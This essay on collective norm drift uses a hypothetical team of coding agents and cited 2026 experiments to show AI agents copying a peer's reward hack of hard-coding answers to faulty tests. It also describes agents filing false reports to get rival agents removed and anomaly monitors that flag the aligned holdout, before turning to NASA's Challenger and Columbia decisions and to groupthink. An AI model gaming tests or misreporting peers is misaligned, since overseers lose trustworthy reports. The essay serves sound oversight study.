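# Collective norm drift that makes aligned AI agents look like the deviants

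## What does it mean for an aligned agent to look like the deviant?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, acts through software tools and adjusts to the results. Companies increasingly run agents in groups that read one another's work, exchange messages and share files. Like groups of people, these groups can develop norms, which are patterns of behaviour that members follow partly because they see others follow them or expect approval for doing so. Norm drift is a gradual change in what a group treats as normal, without any decision to change the rule. This makes oversight harder because many safeguards flag the agent that behaves differently from the rest, and once the majority has drifted, that agent may be the one still doing what its designers wanted.

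Suppose a company puts twenty coding agents to work on one codebase. Their instructions forbid them to special-case a test, which means writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer without computing it. If a task is impossible as specified, they must stop and explain why. One task calls for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. One of its five tests treats 1900 as a leap year, which it was not under the Gregorian rule, so correct code fails that test. One agent adds a line that returns "yes" for 1900, the automatic check accepts the work, and the code appears in the team's shared record. Other tasks have similar faults, and over some weeks more agents do the same, until nineteen of them special-case every faulty test they meet. The twentieth leaves those tests failing and reports the faults, so the check rejects its work each time. A monitoring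 program compares each agent's acceptance rate with the team's average and marks the twentieth agent as unreliable, and the company stops sending it work.

The company is invented, but most of the story's details come from experiments. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave the leap-year task to teams of agents. The rule against special-casing and the shared record with its "accepted" and "rejected" labels come from Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, where most of the models cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved like the twentieth agent, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat. Neither study included a reliability score, so the last step of the story goes beyond their findings.

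Each of the nineteen might well have passed a safety test on its own. People usually think of alignment as a property of an individual agent, but *Interactive Alignment* (2026), a research agenda on populations of agents, asks whether it can survive as a property of a group.

### Two meanings of "deviant"

The twentieth agent deviates from what the group does, but the other nineteen deviate from the intended values, so which of them counts as deviant depends on the standard used. The intended values are the behaviour and aims that the designers or principals (the people the agents work for) meant the agents to have, as far as anyone has specified them.

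Sociologists faced this ambiguity long before AI agents existed. Becker (1963) pointed out in *Outsiders* that a purely statistical definition of deviance puts murderers in the same category as redheads, because both are uncommon. Defining deviance as rule-breaking works better but leaves open whose rules count, since a person can break one group's rules by following another's.

*Constructive and Destructive Deviance in Organizations* (Warren, 2003) worked out the combinations for employees. Management researchers had studied theft and sabotage separately from whistle-blowing and principled dissent, although all of these depart from a group's norms. Warren proposed judging each act twice, against the norms of a reference group and against an outside standard. Warren favoured globally held values as the outside standard but allowed researchers to use others, such as a country's laws or the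 safety of consumers. The scheme fits the twenty agents when the intended values are the outside standard. The counts below compare the moment when one agent has special-cased a test with the moment when the monitoring program marks the twentieth agent as unreliable.

| | Behaves as most of the group does | Behaves unlike most of the group |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on the intended values** | Ordinary compliance: 19 agents early, 0 late | Holdout: 0 agents early, 1 late |
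| **Departs from the intended values** | Drifted majority: 0 agents early, 19 late | Faulty agent: 1 agent early, 0 late |

Early in the drift, only the faulty agent behaves unlike the group, so a monitor that flags unusual behaviour correctly flags it. Halfway through, with ten agents on each side, distance from the group gives no information about whether an agent is aligned. Late in the drift, the only unusual agent is the aligned one, and the same monitor wrongly flags it as faulty.

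A holdout is an agent that still acts on the intended values after most of its group has moved away from them. It can become the outlier without changing its behavior.

### What a group does and what it approves

The word "norm" also covers two things that can change at different speeds. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what most members of a group do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most members approve or disapprove of. People easily confuse the two because groups often do what they approve of.

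Psychologists separated the effect of what others do from the effect of what others approve of in an experiment in a hospital parking garage, where 139 visitors returned to find handbills on their windscreens. When the garage was clean, 11% of the drivers threw the handbill on the ground. When the experimenters had strewn it with litter, 41% did. Disapproval of littering is widespread and was no weaker in the littered garage, so visible evidence of what others had done led people to break a rule that still held. When a stranger drew the drivers' attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them, the gap widened, with 6% littering in the clean garage and 54% in the littered one.

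Language-model agents also give different answers about what is typical and what is acceptable, at least when researchers ask about them separately. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play a twenty-round game in which each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. After every round, each agent privately reported what contribution it considered typical and what it considered acceptable. By the last rounds, the agents agreed more closely on the typical amount than on the acceptable one. Agents that gave less than their groupmates received worse ratings from them. The models were small and are now old, and their reports need not reflect anything like a human belief. The method is still useful because several different processes can produce identical behaviour, and only some of them involve a norm.

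That caution applies to the nineteen agents that special-case tests. If each started doing so independently because the faulty test rewards it, the company has a common bug rather than a norm, and fixing its tests would solve the problem. If they do it because the record shows others succeeding that way, then even after the tests are fixed, they may do it again when they encounter another faulty one.

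A descriptive norm can also become an injunctive one. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, a scripted teammate announced that it had hard-coded the expected answer and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." The remark both describes the practice as common and excuses it. Agents that cheated after the announcement were more likely to call cheating normal than agents that cheated alongside a silent teammate.

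The difference between what agents do and what they approve of matters for correction. An anomaly detector compares an agent's behavior with that of the other agents, while a peer vote or complaint reflects what those agents approve of. Early in a drift, a detector might flag an agent that hasn't drifted, even though its peers would still side with it in a vote.

### Where an agent group keeps its norms

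An agent group can keep its norms in places that outlast any member, whereas a group of people keeps them largely in its members' heads. Shared records are the clearest example. Vaid names code repositories, team records and common memories as channels through which one violation can reach every agent, and argues that the "accepted" label from an automatic check supplied the group norm in the experiments. Messages in a team chat can also hold norms, as the scripted teammate's remark illustrates.

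Long-term memory carries a norm past the end of a conversation. The norm can then drift without any change to a model's weights, the numbers set by training, because shared memory feeds the agents' earlier outputs back to them as context. *Agent Drift* (2026) makes this point against safety strategies that concentrate on training. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), drift through memory builds up so slowly, over hundreds of interactions or more, that no single step looks abnormal.

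*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how a stored file helped sustain a false belief among a group of agents. This happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. While organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file under the list's name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The agents had adopted a false fact rather than a rule of conduct, but a team's habit of special-casing tests could be stored in the same files and be just as hard to correct.

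The norm lasts longest in a retrained model. If the company trains its next generation of agents on work that the check accepted, the new agents may start out with the habit even if they never see the old record. Vaid notes that whether a cheat in the training set produces lasting misalignment is still an open problem. A repair has to cover every place the norm is stored. Clearing the chat doesn't change the memory files, and clearing both doesn't change the weights.

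### The three conditions

Drift alone does not make the aligned agent look like the culprit. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. The group's norm shifts away from the intended values.
2. Correction takes its standard from the group.
3. Some agents do not shift.

The second condition concerns the correction mechanism, which is anything that detects unusual behaviour and acts on it, such as a vote, an anomaly detector, a reputation score or a report that leads to removal. A mechanism is consensus-calibrated when its standard is what the group currently does. It can instead use a fixed reference, which is a standard recorded outside the group that does not change when the group's behaviour does.

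As long as the norm does not drift, a consensus-calibrated mechanism is a reasonable, low-effort way to find faulty agents, because the majority's behavior reasonably approximates the intended values. Designers can try to prevent drift by repairing faulty tests, keeping violations out of the shared record, or using what Reid and colleagues call external re-grounding, a periodic check of the facts, terms and standards that agents rely on against a source outside the system.

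If the norm shifts but correction uses a fixed reference, the mechanism flags nineteen agents and clears the twentieth. That many flags may overwhelm the people who have to handle them, but they identify the right agents. A fixed reference can still be wrong. The leap-year test is fixed, since nobody's behaviour updates it, but its error is what starts the problem. The right reference here is the written instruction against special-casing, which is not part of the reliability score.

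Drift is still a problem when the third condition isn't met. If all twenty agents shift, there is no holdout to wrongly accuse, but a monitor that compares agents with one another finds no disagreement and raises no alert. A mechanism that removes the twentieth agent for holding out has the same effect, because that agent's failed tests and fault reports were the only evidence of drift within the group.

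### Failures that resemble it

A single faulty agent and a holdout are both far from the group, so measuring that distance more precisely will not tell them apart. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a scheme for detecting drift in agents that partly accounts for this problem. It treats a high drift score as necessary but not sufficient for action, because an agent may have followed an unfamiliar but correct line of reasoning. A score moderately over the limit therefore triggers a review while the agent stays online. The review would help the twentieth agent only if the reviewer checked its behavior against the instructions, since comparing it with the team's average again would lead to the same mistake.

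Deliberately false reports can also get compliant agents removed. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated competing marketing agents, chatbot services and fishing fleets under norms drawn from real policies, including Meta's advertising rules. Any agent could report another, and in the simplest version a single report removed its target. Misaligned agents used false reports to get rid of competitors, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. The norms stayed fixed, so an outside judge who knew them could show that a report was false. When the group's norms have drifted, however, a report against a holdout can be sincere and accurate by the group's standard, so penalties for lying don't prevent it.

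Collusion differs from drift in a similar way, since colluding agents coordinate towards a goal. In the kind of drift that Reid and colleagues describe, the agents never decide to drift, and each may reason validly from the information it has.

Rules also change for good reasons. If the company's engineers tell the team that a customer's old software treats 1900 as a leap year and that the new code must match it, returning "yes" for 1900 becomes correct, and an agent that keeps reporting a fault is out of date. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as an agent shifting its governing objective without authorisation from an authenticated source. By that definition, a change that many agents have adopted is still drift if no such source authorised it. Cases where the company stays silent are harder. Becker observed that informal rules can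 lapse when nobody enforces them, so if a company watches special-cased code go through for months without objecting, it becomes doubtful whether its rule still stands.

Calling any of this a failure assumes a standard outside the group. Becker held that groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people, and he doubted that many rules have general agreement. Someone who took that view to its extreme could say that the nineteen have made a new rule, the twentieth has broken it, and nothing needs correcting. Warren objects that this reasoning makes whatever a majority does right, so that an employee who refuses to join in workplace harassment does wrong by refusing. The disagreement is often easier to settle for AI agents than for whole societies because somebody has written the agents' instructions down. A rule against special-casing tests covers the leap-year case,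 but if the instructions only asked for "good, practical code", the company might have no way to tell whether the nineteen had drifted or the twentieth had misunderstood.

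## How did NASA come to accept known dangers, and what happened to the engineers who objected?

NASA, the US space agency, had design standards that ruled out both of the faults that later destroyed its space shuttles. Its engineers had assumed that hot gas would never touch the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and its written requirements barred the fuel tank from shedding debris during launch. But gas did reach the seals, and pieces of foam insulation fell off the tank on most flights. As the shuttles kept returning safely, managers gradually came to see both problems as normal. Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986 after a seal failed, and Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 after foam had damaged its wing. Each accident killed seven people.

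The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Step by step, an organisation comes to accept as normal what its own standards once counted as a problem. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, applies the term to both the seals and the foam. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the usual explanation for the decision to launch Challenger before Vaughan's book was groupthink.

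### The O-ring record

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two thin rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. In 1977 the contractor, Morton Thiokol, filled a booster case with pressurised water and found that the pressure opened the joint instead of closing it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Ray also drafted two memos of protest, which a branch chief signed and sent to more senior managers in 1978 and 1979. Investigators found no reply to either. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause serious trouble, and the design stayed the same.

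The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, traces what happened once the shuttle began to fly. The main turning points were these:

| Flight | What inspectors found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches, the first such damage in flight | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
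| STS 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a segment joint and in a nozzle joint | Calculated a maximum possible erosion of 0.090 inches and accepted the risk |
| STS 51-C, January 1985 | At 53°F, the coldest launch so far, gas had blown past primary O-rings in both boosters, and heat had reached a secondary O-ring for the first time | Accepted the risk again |
| STS 51-B, April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary had lost 0.032 inches | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last |
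| STS 61-A, October 1985 | At 75°F, gas had blown past O-rings in two segment joints | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |

The response to 41-B set the pattern. Nobody had expected any erosion, so Thiokol's engineers calculated how deep it could go and got 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Based on this margin of about 5%, managers reclassified erosion from a surprise to an expected condition with a known limit, so the next flight had to meet a weaker standard than the last one.

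The damage on 51-B was almost twice the supposed maximum. Managers concluded that the ring had never sealed because the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal the fault, so they raised the pressure. Thiokol and NASA both knew that higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, through which hot gas could shoot. As they raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

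Managers also kept relying on the backup ring after NASA had officially stopped counting on it. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as a single point of failure because the second ring might not seal once the joint opened. NASA waived its requirement for a backup the following March, less than a week before a launch. Yet at the top-level review in February 1985, managers accepted the erosion partly on grounds of "redundancy". Thiokol's 18-page analysis for the lower-level reviews had identified cold as a factor, but the single chart it prepared for the top-level review left out temperature. Vaughan calls this loss of information between the layers of an organisation "structural secrecy".

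The programme's tracking system made the acceptance hard to reverse. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that a launch constraint obliged managers to check whether the latest damage was still within their "experience base". Every flight that returned safely enlarged that base. After the accident, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, found that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports had tracked it from flight to flight. The mechanism was consensus-calibrated, because managers judged each flight against what the programme had already accepted. Commission member Richard Feynman, a physicist, compared the practice to Russian roulette, since each safe return became a reason to think the next launch less risky.

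Some of Thiokol's engineers grew more worried during 1985. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, warned a vice president in writing that a repeat of the 51-B damage in a segment joint could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but by October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, had written a report that began with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. In December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problems as closed in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed them. When asked why, the engineer Brian Russell told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

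### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked to talk with NASA, and that evening they joined a conference call with managers at Marshall in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida.

The engineers argued that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. An O-ring has to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second of ignition, and cold makes rubber stiff. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol had measured the effect the year before by squeezing an O-ring between metal plates and then separating them. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. After shuttle flight 51-C, Boisjoly had also seen jet-black grease between the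 rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

NASA's managers disputed the reasoning. Someone on the line pointed out that 61-A had also suffered blow-by, at 75°F, so cold could hardly be the whole explanation. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and had flown 24 times without one. Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and it might ground the shuttle until April.

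Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the rocket cases, walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint once more, then gave up when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried again with photographs of the soot and also gave up. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

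At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a new recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, argued against the launch during the break and again after the call. According to the Commission's chronology, the NASA managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

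Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich that night about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the dispute about the seals. At five in the morning they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it. None of the four most senior officials responsible for the launch knew that Thiokol had objected.

Thiokol cut back Boisjoly's and McDonald's responsibilities because of their testimony. Boisjoly left the company and later lectured on engineering ethics. McDonald got his position back after members of Congress protested, and he led the redesign of the joint.

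### How the burden of proof turned round

A flight readiness review normally requires the contractor to show that the hardware is safe. This time, NASA's managers questioned the case against launching the way they usually questioned the case for it. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He noticed the change only days later.

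When the evidence is uncertain, the decision to launch can depend on whether engineers must prove that the shuttle is safe or that it is unsafe. Suppose they put the chance that a seal fails at one in five. With that same estimate, the shuttle stays on the ground if the rule is to launch only when the evidence shows that the risk is below 1%, but it flies if the rule is to delay only when the evidence shows that failure is nearly certain. Feynman made this point to Boisjoly in the hearings, saying that a proof that the seals would fail would have been false for most of them, because five of Challenger's segment joints held even on the day of the accident.

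The demand for numbers made the engineers' case even harder to make. When NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He could only say that conditions were moving "away from goodness" and describe what the recovered hardware looked like. He had been trying to get better data on the rubber since October. Vaughan argued that engineers at Marshall and Thiokol shared a culture in which a technical position needed quantitative support, so a warning based on inspection and judgement counted as opinion. By that standard the engineers had failed to make their case, and several of them partly accepted this.

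The evidence for launching also had weaknesses. Mulloy relied partly on two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed, but they used a laboratory device rather than a real joint. The limit of 0.090 inches had already failed on 51-B. The motor was supposedly qualified for use between 40°F and 90°F, and McDonald protested that a launch at 26°F would violate that written limit. Mulloy replied that the 40°F applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so large a mass of propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold. The written limit gave the objectors little help because the managers decided how to interpret it.

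The link between temperature and joint damage was stronger than it looked that night. The participants compared only the flights with joint damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage to a segment joint, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

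Thiokol's position had a weakness too. The 53°F limit was based on past experience rather than a physical threshold, and McDonald said he could see why NASA had objected to it. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying "under normal circumstances, normal being within the data base we had". The engineers had therefore partly drifted with everyone else. They no longer insisted that gas must never touch an O-ring, as Ray and the original design had, and only refused to go beyond the damage they had already accepted. Objectors who have partly moved with the group are easier to argue down, because their opponents can ask how this case differs from the last one they accepted.

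### Why acceptance looked like conformity

Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken rules to meet the launch schedule, but concluded from NASA's records that most of what outsiders took for violations had followed NASA's own procedures. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by an aviation safety consultancy, also reports this finding. A waiver was a formal step with paperwork and signatures, and Mulloy had the authority to grant it. Calling for a management decision when engineers disagreed was ordinary practice, and even Boisjoly said that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide otherwise. Mulloy similarly defended his silence towards Aldrich on the grounds that the launch broke no launch rule, so the matter belonged to the booster project.

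Under these procedures, the objectors looked like the irregular ones. Thiokol had certified the boosters as ready on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings. Its engineers raised the issue the night before launch, with some of their charts handwritten, and asked for a limit that was not in any rule. They were contradicting a position their own company had repeatedly signed. Like the twentieth coding agent, they looked unreliable because NASA judged them by a standard under which the damage that worried them was already acceptable.

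The evidence suggests that NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, but not always. NASA's problem-reporting rules required Marshall to tell the next level of management about launch constraints, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not done so for the constraint of July 1985. Aldrich testified that other failures to inform his office also went against the documented channels.

### Foam strikes before Columbia

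NASA redesigned the joint but kept accepting damage elsewhere on the shuttle that had not yet caused an accident. The external tank held extremely cold propellants and was covered in foam. Thick pieces of foam shaped by hand, called bipod ramps, surrounded the struts that attached the orbiter. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris on Columbia's first flight in 1981 forced NASA to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear that flight had they known about the debris beforehand.

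The first known loss of foam from a bipod ramp came in 1983, when a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches broke away. Managers logged it as an In-Flight Anomaly, a category that required them to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. They closed the entry once technicians had repaired the orbiter, without addressing why the foam had come off. After another such loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided it was not a safety issue. By 1993 managers were closing foam losses as "in-family", meaning within the programme's experience.

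The official definition of "in-family" allowed the standard to shift. It covered problems that the programme had previously experienced, analysed and understood. Performance outside the design limits could also count if it had happened before and the programme had specifically approved it. An approved violation then became part of the baseline for the next decision.

A debris strike in 1988 should have interrupted the process. The orbiter Atlantis came back with 707 marks on its tiles and one tile missing. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the commander told the Board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. The debris came from a booster, not the tank, and NASA closed the matter after changing the material.

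In October 2002 a piece of bipod foam struck a booster and left a gouge about four inches wide. Analysts who had studied the launch photographs recommended logging it as an In-Flight Anomaly. Managers declined, for the first time after a known bipod loss, and instead assigned an "action" to find the cause. Its due date slipped until after Columbia's next mission. At the readiness review for the intervening flight, the tank project listed reasons why it was safe to fly, including that foam had not yet caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% probability that no foam would come off the same place. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted seven losses on the 72 flights with images clear enough to tell, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss on the next two flights was about 19%.

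### The requests for images

Foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003. The orbiter stayed in space for 16 days, which gave engineers much more time than Thiokol's engineers had in 1986, but they had no view of the wing. Military satellites and telescopes might have photographed it, and Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager with the necessary clearance, agreed to pursue a request from the photo analysts, according to a case study by NASA (2013). Contractor engineers had meanwhile classified the strike as "out-of-family", which meant it was of more concern than earlier strikes. Spaceflight Now's summary of the Board's findings lists three separate requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

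Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked other managers whether any of them had a formal requirement for the pictures. None said they did, and Ham had the request to the Defense Department cancelled without consulting the engineers analysing the strike. Those engineers made up the Debris Assessment Team, a group of more than thirty people. NASA slides list whether the strike was in-family or out-of-family among the questions that puzzled them.

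Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer who represented NASA's Johnson Space Center on that team, had asked for images through his own engineering managers. After learning of the refusal, he wrote an email that called it wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" and cited NASA's posters urging staff to speak up about safety. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators he had not wanted to bypass his superiors.

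The engineers again had to prove that there was a danger, and this time it was harder to do. To justify a request for images, they had to show that the damage was probably dangerous, and the images were the best way to show that. Without them, the team relied on a computer model that wasn't designed for such a large piece of foam, and the team's analysis did not establish a threat to the flight. Managers took this as grounds for going ahead. Thiokol's engineers had at least stated their objection to the people making the decision, but Rocha's sharpest warning never reached the managers.

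On 21 January Ham wrote to Ron Dittemore, the programme manager, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." She meant the case for flying after the October foam loss, which neither of them had challenged at the time. The Board concluded that Ham's questions about foam mostly concerned the schedule for the next mission rather than the danger to this one.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that several practices from the time of the 1986 Challenger accident had returned by 2003, including little concern about departures from expected performance and a safety organisation that stayed silent. NASA had created a headquarters safety office after Challenger but had not given it the direct authority that the Rogers Commission recommended. The Board proposed an independent technical authority.

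### Disputes over Vaughan's account

The Columbia findings are weaker support for Vaughan's theory than they appear, because she joined that investigation and largely wrote the chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes. The record of foam losses can be checked without her theory, but the Board's interpretation of that record is not independent confirmation of the theory.

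Vaughan's critics give more weight to the schedule. Boisjoly felt that Thiokol's managers were under great pressure to launch, and the Rogers Commission concluded that they had reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. In 2002 the shuttle programme was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 and had no spare days left in its schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this deadline might well have subtly influenced how NASA handled the foam. Vaughan did not deny such pressure, but argued that it shaped what seemed reasonable to people and that they did not knowingly risk lives to meet deadlines. The timing favours a mixed explanation. Managers were already calling foam an accepted risk in 1992, ten years before the deadline put pressure on them, so the deadline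 cannot have started the drift, but it may explain why they broke with their usual practice in October 2002.

A further disagreement concerns blame, since it is hard to hold any one person responsible if people mostly conformed to a shared culture. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Rogers Commission's harsher view that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster* (1989), which Boisjoly wrote with Ellen Foster Curtis and Eugene Mellican, argues that large organisations dilute individual responsibility and tries to restore it. The strongest evidence for their side is the telephone call to Aldrich, in which Mulloy discussed recovery ships but did not mention a two-hour argument about the seals, though no procedure prevented him from doing so. General Donald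 Kutyna, a commissioner, observed that anyone who had just argued with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off would at least tell the pilot. Culture can explain why Mulloy thought the matter closed, but he could still have chosen to mention it.

Hindsight complicates all of these judgements. Investigators know which anomaly led to the accident, but the participants had to pick it out from many others. Vaughan stressed that the warnings looked mixed and weak at the time, since damage occurred on warm flights as well as cold ones and long stretches passed without trouble. The same caution applies to the calculation of 1 in 300, because the Commission drew its line between cold and warm flights after the accident. It also applies to the theory, because researchers study normalization of deviance mainly where it ended in disaster. Organisations accept many departures from a design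 that turn out to be harmless, so how often acceptance is a mistake cannot be inferred from two lost shuttles.

However, people could have recognised the shuttle programme's drift without hindsight by comparing its flights with documents written before the first launch, rather than with earlier flights. Ray called the joint unacceptable in 1977, four years before that launch, and the original specification banned shedding debris.

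## Why do groups press, exclude or punish members who keep the original standard?

A group can wear down a member who speaks up, as when Roger Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger and lost. It can also make speaking up seem pointless, as when Rodney Rocha wrote a warning about Columbia's wing and never sent it. Some groups even expel or fine objectors. Some explanations depend on human feelings such as loyalty or the fear of exclusion. Others require only that members copy one another and penalise anyone who differs, which AI agents can do whether or not they feel anything.

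### Groupthink

Groupthink occurs when a cohesive group strives for agreement at the expense of realistic appraisal. The psychologist Irving Janis drew the idea in *Groupthink* from the records of American policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War.

Janis expected groupthink in close-knit groups that were badly organised and under stress. Bad organisation meant isolation from outside experts, a leader who pushed a favoured solution, members with similar values, and no methodical way of comparing options. As The Psychologist summarises the theory, stress could come from an outside threat when members had little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. It could also come from recent failures or a task that seemed too difficult or offered no morally acceptable choice.

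Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Four concern how members see themselves and others. They feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and crudely stereotype their opponents. The other four keep disagreement from surfacing. Members pressure dissenters, censor themselves and mistake silence for unanimity, and some act as "mindguards", who shield the leader and the group from unwelcome information.

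Pressure on dissenters can be friendly. According to a historian who had worked in the government, President Johnson's advisers "domesticated" colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War. A doubter could stay if he kept his doubts from outsiders and didn't challenge the group's basic assumptions. Johnson greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." The joke treated an objection to the bombing as a quirk of the person who raised it. President Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else about the Bay of Pigs plan, but whenever someone expressed a doubt, he let the CIA's representatives rebut it at once instead of asking who shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked members for their votes but didn't call on Arthur Schlesinger, the only man there he knew had serious misgivings.

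Schlesinger had set out strong objections in a memorandum, but in the meetings he raised only what he later called "a few timid questions". The others could take his silence for agreement. But even Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held widely different assumptions about the plan. The president's brother Robert acted as a mindguard when he took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him that the president had made up his mind and needed everyone's help. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, heard strong objections from three officials outside the group and did not pass them on.

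Janis argued that the more accepted members of such groups feel, the less they worry about being punished for disagreeing, but the more they want to avoid disunity, so they come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that McCauley questioned this in 1989 after re-examining Janis's cases. He found that members had agreed in public without being persuaded in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, but had come to believe in the policy in four other decisions that fitted groupthink. A private poll might therefore reveal a holdout's silent allies in the first kind of group, but it would find none in the second.

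### How the theory has fared

"Groupthink" entered a Webster's dictionary within three years of Janis's 1972 book, but few researchers tested the theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. They concluded that studies rarely found the full set of effects and that few experiments produced the bad decisions groupthink is supposed to cause. They also concluded that no research had confirmed the whole causal chain from conditions to symptoms to poor decisions.

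Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink, but these studies gave it little support. In three of the laboratory studies Esser reviewed, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of looser ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts, although one of the three found that cohesive groups discouraged dissent more. Tetlock and colleagues analysed ten historical cases statistically and also found no support for cohesion or stress as causes, but they did find support for faults in a group's organisation and procedures.

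The evidence on leadership held up better. When leaders pushed a solution, groups generally discussed fewer facts and proposals. In a 1985 experiment by Leana, groups whose directive leader announced a solution early tended to accept it, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with their own solutions. A leader can therefore produce apparent consensus without changing members' minds.

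In a review called *So Right It's Wrong*, Baron (2005) drew a different conclusion from the weak results, arguing that Janis described the symptoms well but was wrong about when they occur. Ordinary groups also suppress dissent and drift towards extreme positions, without a crisis or strong personal bonds, as long as members identify with the group, share a norm and doubt their own judgement. This would explain why experimenters found so little difference between cohesive and loose groups, since both would show the symptoms. It also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any group would qualify.

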